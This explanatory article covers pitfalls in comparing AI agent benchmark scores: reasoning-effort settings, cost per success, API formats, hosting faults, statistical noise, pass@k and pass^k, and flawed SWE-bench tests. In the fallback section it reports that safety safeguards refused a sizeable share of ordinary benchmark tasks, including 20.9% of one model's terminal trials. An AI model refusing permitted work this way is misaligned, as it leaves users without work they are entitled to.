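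Artificial Analysis notes that the default reasoning effort setting is medium. A customer who doesn't change it gets the model that scored 52, whereas OpenAI's launch table listed the model's best score at any effort level.

Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern on an earlier version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model's five effort levels used between 13.1 million and 143.7 million output tokens, an elevenfold difference, and scored between 58 and 66. Moving from extra high to max effort raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76.

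Developers use similar names for these levels, but the same name doesn't mean the same amount of thinking. On the same index, Fable 5.1 used slightly more output tokens at low effort (13.1 million) than GPT-5.6 Sol used at medium (12 million). Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% at high effort and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1% at max. The "high" and "max" labels don't show which of those two models used more computation.

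Epoch AI warns on its *Terminal-Bench* page that some product harnesses impose a reasoning effort level or change it during a run, in ways that an outside evaluator can neither see nor correct.

Comparing models at different effort levels can reverse their ranking, even when the gap between them is large at equal effort. On the current Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5 scores 44 at max effort, which is one point above GPT-6 Astra at low effort but 13 points below Astra at max.

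### Comparing models at the same cost

Leaderboards usually show models at or near their highest effort. This suits readers who want to know the most a model can do, but spending can differ between models. The runs below come from Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 4.0. Each score matches a whole number of successes in 330 attempts, or five attempts per task. The last column shows the run's listed cost divided by its number of successes, assuming that cost covers all 330 attempts.

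| Model | Effort | Score | Total tokens | Cost of run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | 64.8% | 8.0 billion | $4,700 | $22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Max | 61.8% | 19.4 billion | $7,300 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $3,300 | $17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | 58.2% | 1.5 billion | $600 | $3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 57.9% | 2.7 billion | $6,200 | $32 |
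| Claude Opus 5 | Extra high | 53.9% | 6.9 billion | $6,100 | $34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Max | 12.4% | 21.6 billion | $9,600 | $234 |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have the same score and used about the same number of tokens, but Astra's run cost more than five times as much. Nearly all of that difference must come from OpenAI's prices. Token counts are therefore a better guide than dollar cost to how much work a model did. Dollar cost better reflects what a customer would pay, but a price change can alter it without any change in the model. Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text when it released Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis calculated that without the cut, a task would have cost about $5.16 instead of $3.76.

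Sonnet 5 cost more to run than Opus 5 on these tasks, but less at max effort on the Intelligence Index, where Artificial Analysis (2026) measured $1.53 per task for Sonnet 5 and $2.03 for Opus 5 in July. Artificial Analysis also found that Opus 5 could beat Sonnet 5 for less money at high or extra high effort. So a stronger model at a moderate setting can be a better buy than a weaker one at full effort, which a table of maximum scores doesn't show.

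The order of two models can also reverse when they have the same budget. On the September version of the index, Fable 5.1 scored 66 at max effort and Opus 5 scored 63. Opus 5 cost $2.34 per task at max, and Fable 5.1 cost more than that even at extra high. A customer with $2.34 to spend on each task could therefore run Opus 5 at max, but Fable 5.1 only at high or lower. Fable's lowest setting scored 58. Opus 5 would come out ahead if Fable's best setting within the budget scored below 63.

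The outcome can also depend on whether usage is measured in tokens or dollars. Fable 5.1 keeps its lead when the unit is output tokens. Artificial Analysis found that for every model variant scoring above GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort, some setting of Fable 5.1 scored at least as high with no more tokens. Opus 5 does better when the unit is dollars because its tokens cost half as much as Fable 5.1's.

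Matching costs changed the result of a comparison between two OpenAI models. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on the Intelligence Index at max effort. Astra used about 10% fewer tokens, but OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, and the average task cost 75% more. A user has to lower Astra's effort to spend the same on both models, and Artificial Analysis found that Astra mostly trailed Sol at matched cost.

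On coding, the same comparison favored Astra instead. Astra used a third as many tokens as Sol on the Coding Agent Index, which roughly cancelled its higher price, and scored 2 points more for about the same cost. It also matched Claude Fable 5's score of 67 at less than half the cost per task. A cost ranking from one set of tasks can't be applied to another, because a model may save many tokens on one kind of work and few on another.

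A reader choosing a model for a fixed budget needs each model's score and cost at several effort levels. If one model scores higher at every cost, it is the better buy on those tasks. If each model scores higher at some costs, the better choice depends on how much the reader wants to spend. Readers can't tell which is the case from a table with one score per model.

### The interface to the model

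Evaluators usually access a model through an application programming interface (API), which the harness uses to send requests and receive replies. Many companies accept requests in the format of OpenAI's Chat Completions API, so an evaluator can test their models with the same code. However, Epoch AI notes that Anthropic supports only some of its features in that format, and that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API.

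The largest reported difference concerns M2, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. M2 thinks between its tool calls and works best when it can see that earlier thinking. But the standard Chat Completions format has no way to send the thinking back to the model with the next request. MiniMax (2025) tested M2 with its earlier reasoning kept and with it discarded:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference in points |
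|---|---|---|---|
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

Epoch AI cites the 23 points as the difference on tau-bench between MiniMax's own API and the standard format, but MiniMax varied only whether the model could see its earlier reasoning. MiniMax also offers a version of the Chat Completions format with an extra field for the reasoning, so evaluators can keep the familiar format without losing the points. Evaluators can still lose them on an API that supports the feature if they forget to send the reasoning back, a mistake MiniMax says it often saw in other people's software.

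MiniMax published these figures about its own model to persuade people to connect to it properly, and it doesn't give the number of runs behind them. But the pattern fits the ARC-AGI-3 results. The effect is smallest on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent's changes stay on disk, whereas in a customer-service conversation, how the model interprets the policy and plans to handle the customer's request is mostly in its reasoning.

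### Hosting companies

Many companies host the same open-weight models and charge for access. Epoch AI tested whether the choice of host affects benchmark scores. It ran five open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond through different hosts and averaged four runs for each. It also ran GLM-4.6 on tau-bench's retail tasks. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers.

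Every model's scores differed between hosts, by varying amounts, and Epoch AI identified several causes. Some hosts refused requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty or unfinished replies, or stopped the model at a lower token limit than they advertised. Some limits were too low to run GPQA-Diamond on gpt-oss-120b, which needs more than 32,000 tokens for that test. Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the effort setting from OpenRouter, the service that passed on the requests, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same there at low, medium and high effort.

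Epoch AI considers the host the largest source of variation in how evaluators access models, particularly open ones. Its treatment of failed requests makes the differences between hosts look larger than they would in its published results. Epoch normally resolves such errors before reporting a score, though a less careful evaluator might not. The problem was worse for GLM-4.6, then a new model, than for the more established Qwen3. Hosts tend to fix their errors over time, but evaluators want to publish results as soon as a model comes out.

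Small faults can do more damage in agentic tests because an agent sends many requests for each task. Suppose a host cuts off one reply in 200, at random. On a multiple-choice test with one request per question, this can lower the score by at most half a percentage point on average. If an agent makes 100 requests, the chance that all the replies arrive intact is

(1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so about 39% of attempts contain at least one damaged reply. How many of those attempts fail depends on the harness. One that detects the fault and repeats the request may lose nothing, while one that treats an unfinished reply as the end of the run will submit whatever the agent has done so far.

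An evaluator can check a host by trying to reproduce a known score or by comparing the host with the developer's own service. However, Epoch AI says the developer's service often has weaker data security guarantees, which is a drawback for anyone testing with private tasks.

### Requests that a different model answers

Anthropic's safeguards can stop Claude Fable 5 from answering requests that they flag as risky. According to the deeplearning.ai article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the API then returns a refusal. Evaluators can count the task as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, try it. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, Opus 4.8 took over on roughly 8% of tasks.

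If all tasks count equally, the gap between the two scoring methods ranges from zero, when Opus 4.8 solves none of the tasks it takes over, to 8 points, when it solves all of them. Neither score measures Fable 5 alone, because the first includes the effect of its safeguards and the second includes Opus 4.8's work. The second does describe what a customer with the fallback turned on would get. For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reports that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output tokens, but a share of tokens can't be converted into a similar limit on the score.

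For its coding index, Artificial Analysis accepts work that a fallback model completes. If the developer's safety system blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis repeats it up to 10 times and gives zero if every repeat fails. If the model itself refuses and ends the attempt, it gives zero without repeating the attempt. Artificial Analysis also publishes the share of blocked attempts, which limits how much blocking can have affected a score. For example, a blocked rate of 2% can have lowered a model's score by at most 2 points.

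## Random variation and the counting of attempts

An evaluator can run the same model twice with the same harness, hardware and budget and get different scores. LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* describes two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent. One scored 70.6% and the other 72.8%, and 53 of the 500 tasks passed in one run but failed in the other. If the runs had come from two different models, a results table would have shown one leading by 2.2 points.

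Averaging over many runs would remove this variation, but the score would still depend on which tasks the benchmark contains. The 500 tasks are a small sample of the bugs its makers could have chosen. A model that solved the same 360 of them on every run might solve 350 or 370 from another set of 500 similar tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls run variation "prediction noise" and task variation "data noise".

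### The standard error of a score

The standard error measures how far chance is likely to move a score from the model's true success rate. If a model makes one attempt at each of n tasks and solves a share p of them, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 50% on 66 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0, has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 66) ≈ 0.062, or 6.2 points. A score of 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 points on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so 50% on 66 tasks is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 62%.

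The formula covers both run variation and task variation, but it assumes that the benchmark's makers drew the tasks independently and at random from a large pool. Real benchmarks don't quite meet this assumption. SWE-bench's tasks, for example, come from only 12 projects, and a model that handles Django code well may do well on all the Django tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for such groups of related tasks. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. The formula probably understates the uncertainty for SWE-bench too, though by an unknown amount.

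Another mistake is to count attempts as if they were tasks. Five attempts at each of 66 tasks give 330 results, but they don't tell an evaluator as much as 330 different tasks would. With K attempts per task, the standard error is

√((V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n)

where V_tasks is the variance in difficulty between tasks and V_runs is the average variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts shrink only V_runs / K. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models five attempts at each of 99 programming problems. Treating the attempts as independent problems made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

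In that experiment, about 80% of problems had the same outcome on all five attempts, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. But the models wrote each solution in a single reply, and agents may be less consistent. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of GLM-5.1 five times, 16 of its 32 coding scenarios had mixed outcomes, though the researchers had picked a mid-range model because it would show variation.

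Published margins of error often cover only the variation between repeated runs. Snorkel AI says its margins for Terminal-Bench 4.0 reflect this variation. These margins help to show whether a model would repeat its score on the same 66 tasks, but they understate the uncertainty about how it would perform on other terminal work. *EvoWeb* (2026), a web development benchmark, similarly warns that its own error bars don't account for the choice of its 32 applications.

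### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If two models took separate samples of tasks, one might lead because it got the easier sample. The standard error of the gap would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 1.4 times that of a single score. When both models attempt the same tasks, they tend to find the same ones hard, and much of the task variation cancels out:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

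The covariance, Cov(A, B), is larger the more the two models' successes and failures coincide.

With one attempt per task, the calculation needs only the tasks on which the models disagree. If model A alone solves W_A tasks and model B alone solves W_B, the lead measured in standard errors is approximately

z = (W_A − W_B) / √(W_A + W_B)

By convention, a lead is statistically significant if z exceeds 1.96, because chance would produce a gap that large in either direction only 5% of the time. A two-point lead on SWE-bench Verified is ten tasks. That lead gives a z of 2.7 if A alone solves 12 tasks and B alone solves 2, but only 1.0 if those counts are 55 and 45. The two Qwen runs must have split their 53 disagreements 32 to 21, which gives a z of 1.5, an unsurprising result for two runs of one model.

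Many evaluators publish only total scores. In those cases, readers can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared many pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired gap is roughly the standard error of one model's score. The table below uses this rule to give the smallest lead that would be significant with one attempt per task.

| Tasks and score | Smallest significant lead, separate samples | Smallest significant lead, same tasks |
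|---|---|---|
| 66 tasks at 50% | 17.1 points | 12.1 points |
| 500 tasks at 80% | 5.0 points | 3.5 points |
| 731 tasks at 80% | 4.1 points | 2.9 points |

Anthropic's advice to doubt leads under three points concerned hardware. On a benchmark as small as Terminal-Bench 4.0, chance alone is reason to doubt much larger leads.

Repeated attempts can lower these thresholds considerably. Pairing removes much of the task variation, so most of what remains is usually run variation, as Wang found across most benchmarks. In one example, Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The paired gap had a z of 1.7 with one attempt per task and 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions from each training run. Repetition can therefore reduce uncertainty more in a comparison between similar models than it did in the single scores from Zhou and colleagues'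 experiment.

### The same agent, ten times

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) contains the largest direct measurement of run variation in agents. The researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, in two harnesses and at two temperatures, which control how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories.

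Within a single configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview, for example, averaged 31.4% in one harness, with individual runs between 28.8% and 32.4%. Two typical runs differ by less than these extremes. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.1 points for the difference between two runs. A developer who tested an unchanged agent twice could easily see its score rise by two points.

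Even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose its most likely token, its output can vary between runs. Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic can depend on how the server groups requests, and this occasionally changes which token is most likely. The scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. For DeepSWE-preview in the same harness, temperature 0 also lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

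One Django task shows how a tiny difference between runs can decide the outcome. The agent had to add a method to `Paginator`, a class that splits long lists into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run looked for the class in one file and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

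Trivial differences in wording could change the rest of a run because each token depends on all the text before it. A different phrase made a different command more likely, the command returned different output, and that output shaped the next decision. DeepSWE-preview's runs typically diverged at the fifth token at its usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences but did not test this. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, offers some support, since its scores varied most on complex tasks involving several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make.

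According to Bjarnason and colleagues, an evaluator would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a two-point improvement 80% of the time, assuming the median standard deviation. Detecting a one-point improvement would take 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed. These figures apply only to runs on the same 500 tasks. The three models were also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and scores have less room to vary when a model solves 95% of the tasks.

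Rankings can still be meaningful despite variation of this size when the gaps are large. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can make programs faster, compared three runs of eight agents. Their scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last every time, and only agents with similar scores changed places.

### Pass@k and pass^k

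Repeated attempts can also answer questions that an average doesn't. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. Then

pass@3 = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

pass^3 = 0.7³ = 34.3%

Pass@k suits work in which someone can check each attempt and keep a good one. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for work such as changing customers' bookings, where every failure affects somebody.

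An evaluator doesn't know the true 70% and has to estimate both measures from n attempts, of which c succeeded. For each task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With seven successes in ten attempts, there are 120 possible groups of three attempts. One group contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so the estimates are 119/120 = 99.2% for pass@3 and 35/120 = 29.2% for pass^3.

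Putting the observed 70% into the simpler formulas instead gives biased estimates. The estimate of pass@k is too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed, and the estimate of pass^k is too high. The estimators above are right on average, though any one estimate can be off, as these are.

The evaluator calculates each measure task by task and then averages over the benchmark, because the overall score alone isn't enough to calculate them. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use, Kimi K3 averaged 73.8% over three attempts. It solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once (pass@3) and 58.8% every time (pass^3), so 28.8% had mixed results and 12.4% were never solved. If every task had been equally hard, the same average would have implied a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 40%.

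Bjarnason and colleagues found wider gaps on SWE-bench Verified. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. All three figures describe the same agent, so a table that lists any of them under "SWE-bench Verified" is incomplete unless it names the metric.

### Averaging, choosing and combining attempts

An evaluator who runs several attempts at each task can average the results to estimate pass@1, because each attempt counts equally and none affects another. More attempts make the estimate more precise without biasing it.

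In best-of-several, the system makes several attempts, and a selector, such as a second model or a set of tests the agent wrote, picks one to submit. On the task with a 70% success rate, choosing at random from three attempts would still score 70%, while a perfect selector would score 97.3%. Chen and colleagues measured the effect with an early coding model, which solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt. When the system made 100 attempts and submitted the one with the highest average probability per token according to the model, it solved 44.5%. Selecting with the benchmark's own hidden tests raised the figure to 77.5%, but that is pass@100, and a customer doesn't have those tests.

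"Parallel" means only that the attempts ran at the same time. If the evaluator averages their scores, the result still estimates pass@1. But some systems let parallel agents divide the work or merge their findings into one answer, which can succeed even when every agent would have failed alone. On BrowseComp, R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a multi-agent system, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% and 88.5%. Comparing Opus 4.8's multi-agent score with Mythos 5's single-agent score would put Opus 4.8 ahead, although it scores lower when both models use the same setup.

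Choosing or combining attempts raises the score by using information that a single attempt doesn't have. Such a score can fairly describe a product that works this way, if the stated cost includes every attempt, but it isn't comparable to another model's pass@1. OpenAI reports single-attempt and multiple-attempt results separately for SRE-Bench, a reverse engineering test. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of its tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

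### Judging a two-point lead

If both models' results for each task are public, a reader can compare them directly. Otherwise, the published totals can still set limits on the role of chance:

1. Check that both scores are pass@1 on the same tasks under the same conditions.
2. Find the number of tasks, n, and the number of attempts at each, K.
3. Take p midway between the two scores and calculate s = √(p(1 − p) / n). By Wang's rule of thumb, s is the standard error of the lead with one attempt per task.
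4. Divide s by √K. This is the standard error if averaging reduced all of the variation. If it reduced none, the standard error is still s, so the true value lies between the two.
5. Multiply both limits by 1.96. Chance can readily explain a lead below the lower result, but not one above the higher result. A lead between them needs the results for each task.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 84.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 82.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a lead of 1.6 points. According to Digital Applied (2026), scores in the system card are averages over five trials unless marked otherwise. With 89 tasks and p = 83.5%, the standard error s is 3.93 points, and dividing by √5 gives 1.76. The lead is well below both resulting thresholds, 3.4 and 7.7 points, so these scores are not good evidence that Fable 5 would beat Opus 4.8 on other terminal tasks.

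Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were also tested under different conditions. Digital Applied reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on this benchmark triggered a safety refusal and passed to Opus 4.8 partway through, so Opus 4.8 did part of the work behind Fable 5's score. Mythos 5, which avoids most of this fallback, scored 88.0%. Its 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8 falls between the thresholds, and only the results for each task could show whether it is significant.

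A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts can calculate how many a lead would need to be significant. For example, Artificial Analysis has Kimi K3.1 Pro two points ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on Terminal-Bench 4.0. With 66 tasks and p = 66.2%, s is 5.8 points. Even if averaging reduced all of the variation, a two-point lead would need at least 33 attempts per task to be significant.

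## Faulty tests and graders

Running an agent more times averages out random variation in its score, but it doesn't correct a faulty verifier, which can make the same mistake on every run. A verifier can fail correct work, which lowers the score, or pass incorrect work, which raises it. Auditors have found many errors of both kinds in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

### How a verifier goes wrong

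Most of these errors arise because programmers wrote the tests for one particular fix. They may have discussed its details, but the agent usually sees only a description of the problem.

Tests can require details that the task description never mentions. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the agent has to make the diagram generator in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show the types that programmers declare in their code. The programmer who originally added this feature put part of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the new tests import that function by name. If an agent makes the diagrams correct without creating a function of that name, it still fails because the tests crash before they check anything.

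A prompt can also leave out work that the tests require. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the answer 0 in some cases. The pull request fixed this and two other problems. Its tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only the missing 0. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

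Weak tests can let incomplete work pass. One SWE-bench Pro task, from a tool called Flipt that switches software features on and off, asks the agent to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests check only error cases. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a cache that never stores or returns anything would pass.

Finally, a prompt can mislead the agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

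### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details that the task description did not state, and in 18.8% they checked for functions it did not mention. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

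Because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 found hard, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of its 500, and the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit may contain more. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. They based this on 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five leaderboard entries had solved, 14 of which they judged invalid. They had tried to judge strictly, so part of the disagreement is probably about how much an engineer should be able to infer from a short bug report.

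OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an automated filter that read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspicious. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents inspected each project's code and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts could be too low.

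The reviewers disagreed most about weak tests, which engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro without naming a replacement.

### Other audits and Scale AI's repairs

An independent reviewer checked 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with Claude's help and found that weak tests were especially common. The reviewer also found a Flipt task whose tests require a wrong answer, because the benchmark makers took them from a version of the code in which "is not one of" mistakenly worked the same way as "is one of".

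Datacurve, the startup behind the competing benchmark DeepSWE, audited individual attempts. According to VentureBeat, it ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random Pro tasks and had a language model judge whether each attempt solved the problem. Pro's tests passed wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and failed correct ones 24% of the time. Both figures appear to be shares of all attempts, because their sum roughly matches VentureBeat's report that about a third of verdicts were wrong. If so, the errors lowered the average score by 15.5 points (24 − 8.5).

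On DeepSWE, the same method found error rates of only 0.3% and 1.1%. Datacurve has an obvious interest in that comparison, and a model made the judgments. But *SWEPatchTest* (2026) found a similar contrast when it applied one model-based audit to several benchmarks. The audit accepted the tests for 110 of 113 tasks in DeepSWE and 278 of 300 in SWE-bench Multilingual, but only 461 of 731 in Pro.

Scale AI's response was, in effect, a repaired edition of Pro, published in October 2026 with the AI company Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. They counted each task once, under its main defect:

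| Defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 | Too low |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Too low |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | Too high |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 | Too high |
| The grading setup or container decides the result | 228 | 19 | Too low |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

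The 480 repaired or removed tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. But about half of them needed changes only to the grading setup, such as fixing a script that ran all of a project's tests when only a few were needed. The first three rows, which most closely match OpenAI's categories, total 190 tasks, or 26%, close to the 27.4% in OpenAI's agent-assisted review. Scale's own engineers therefore broadly confirmed OpenAI's finding, though the two groups may not have flagged the same tasks.

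The engineers added missing requirements to the instructions but never changed a test to match an instruction. For edits prompted by the audits, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a fix from the new instructions. The edit stayed only if that fix passed the tests.

One repaired task asks the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. Two agents followed the instructions and reported an application as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. After the engineers added an instruction to drop the `.app` ending, all five systems they compared solved the task, which no earlier setup had solved.

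Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the new edition. The best score on the old edition was 80.3%, by Claude Mythos 5. The gap suggests that most of the leading models' remaining failures on Pro did not come from a lack of skill. It doesn't show how much faulty tests lowered the old scores, because the models differ, 89 tasks were removed and the new instructions include more information.

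### Why the broken tasks do not set a ceiling

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the highest possible score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%

Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, so it failed an average of 22.5 tasks per run. Even if all those failures were among the 82 flawed tasks, it must have passed at least 59 of them.

Pro's scores also exceed the apparent limit. If no model could pass the broken tasks, OpenAI's counts of 200 and 249 would limit scores to 72.6% and 65.9%, yet Mythos 5 reached 80.3%. The counts include tasks with weak tests, which are easier to pass and so shouldn't lower the limit. Excluding them raises the limits to about 77% and 75%, still below Mythos 5's score.

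Models can sometimes solve flawed tasks. The pylint tests import `get_annotation` alongside `get_visibility`, so an agent that follows the project's naming habits might choose the right name. A model may also reproduce the published fix from its training data. OpenAI had selected tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, so the selection could include tasks it solved in some of those runs.

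*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measured how often agents pass tasks whose tests are too strict. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and the researchers flagged the task only if both models classified its tests as too strict. On 206 tasks already classified using human reviews and agent results, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-bench Pro (35%). The top 30 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the 117 flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the others.

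A model can therefore score above 83.6%, but only by guessing, inferring or remembering what the tests required on some tasks where the description wasn't enough. An improvement from 90% to 95% may partly reflect better guesses about what a maintainer did years ago.

### Correcting both kinds of error

A score combines the work an agent really completed with the verifier's mistakes:

score = truly solved + wrongly passed − wrongly failed

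Each term is a share of all attempts. Aggarwal and Hu estimated the wrongly failed share by having a model loosen the tests of 108 overly strict tasks, then regrading 2,186 patches, or code changes, that had failed the original tests. Of these, 61% passed. Counting them as solved would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 submissions, or about 7 to 12 points.

This is an upper limit, because a looser test can also accept incorrect solutions. For one pylint task, the loosened test accepted any full file path that mentioned pylint, including wrong ones. When the researchers made the model loosen tests that neither judge had found too strict, 29% of the patches that had failed then passed.

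METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found less evidence of wrongly failed work. Project maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 SWE-bench Verified issues and found valid work for only one issue. But maintainers also care about style, and they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes that METR showed them, so a patch could solve the problem and still not count as valid.

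Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of passing patches were wrong by making the tests stricter in *SWE-ABS*. They had a language model write plausible but wrong fixes, then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed for the top 30 submissions they studied, or 19.8%. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average.

Some rejected patches may be acceptable. In one Django task, the new tests use a number as a database password, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to text. The reference solution converts it, but the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention non-text passwords. An engineer could reasonably call the new test too strict.

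METR's reviews also suggest that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches from five models released in 2024 and 2025, after adjusting for how often maintainers rejected human fixes. The main reason they gave for many of these rejections was code quality, which tests don't measure, so the result is better evidence of how useful the patches were than of how often the tests were wrong.

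The two corrections are similar in size and opposite in direction, so the net error for these submissions could be small even though the tests misjudged many patches. As models improve, wrong failures can lower their scores by less. A model that scores 95.5% can have lost at most 4.5 points this way, but no such limit applies to points gained from wrong passes. Remaining test errors are therefore more likely to raise than to lower the scores of the best models on SWE-bench Verified.

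### When errors change the ranking

Subtracting one model's score from another's gives

score_A − score_B = (T_A − T_B) + (P_A − P_B) − (F_A − F_B)

where T is the share truly solved, P the share wrongly passed and F the share wrongly failed. If the verifier makes the same net error for both models, the gap between their scores is correct even though both scores are wrong.

A task that nobody can pass doesn't quite meet this condition, because it lowers the scores only of models that would otherwise have solved it. Suppose model A would solve 90% of any group of solvable tasks and model B 70%. If 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible, their scores fall to 75.2% and 58.5%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 17, but A stays ahead.

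The ranking can change when grading errors affect some models more than others, for example because one model makes choices closer to the maintainers' or remembers more of their fixes. Weak tests favour a model that handles the reported case but neglects related ones. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, a ByteDance coding agent led the leaderboard with 78.8%, ahead of a system using Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 77.4%. The stronger tests lowered their scores to 62.2% and 65.4%, reversing their order, and changed the rank of all 30 submissions.

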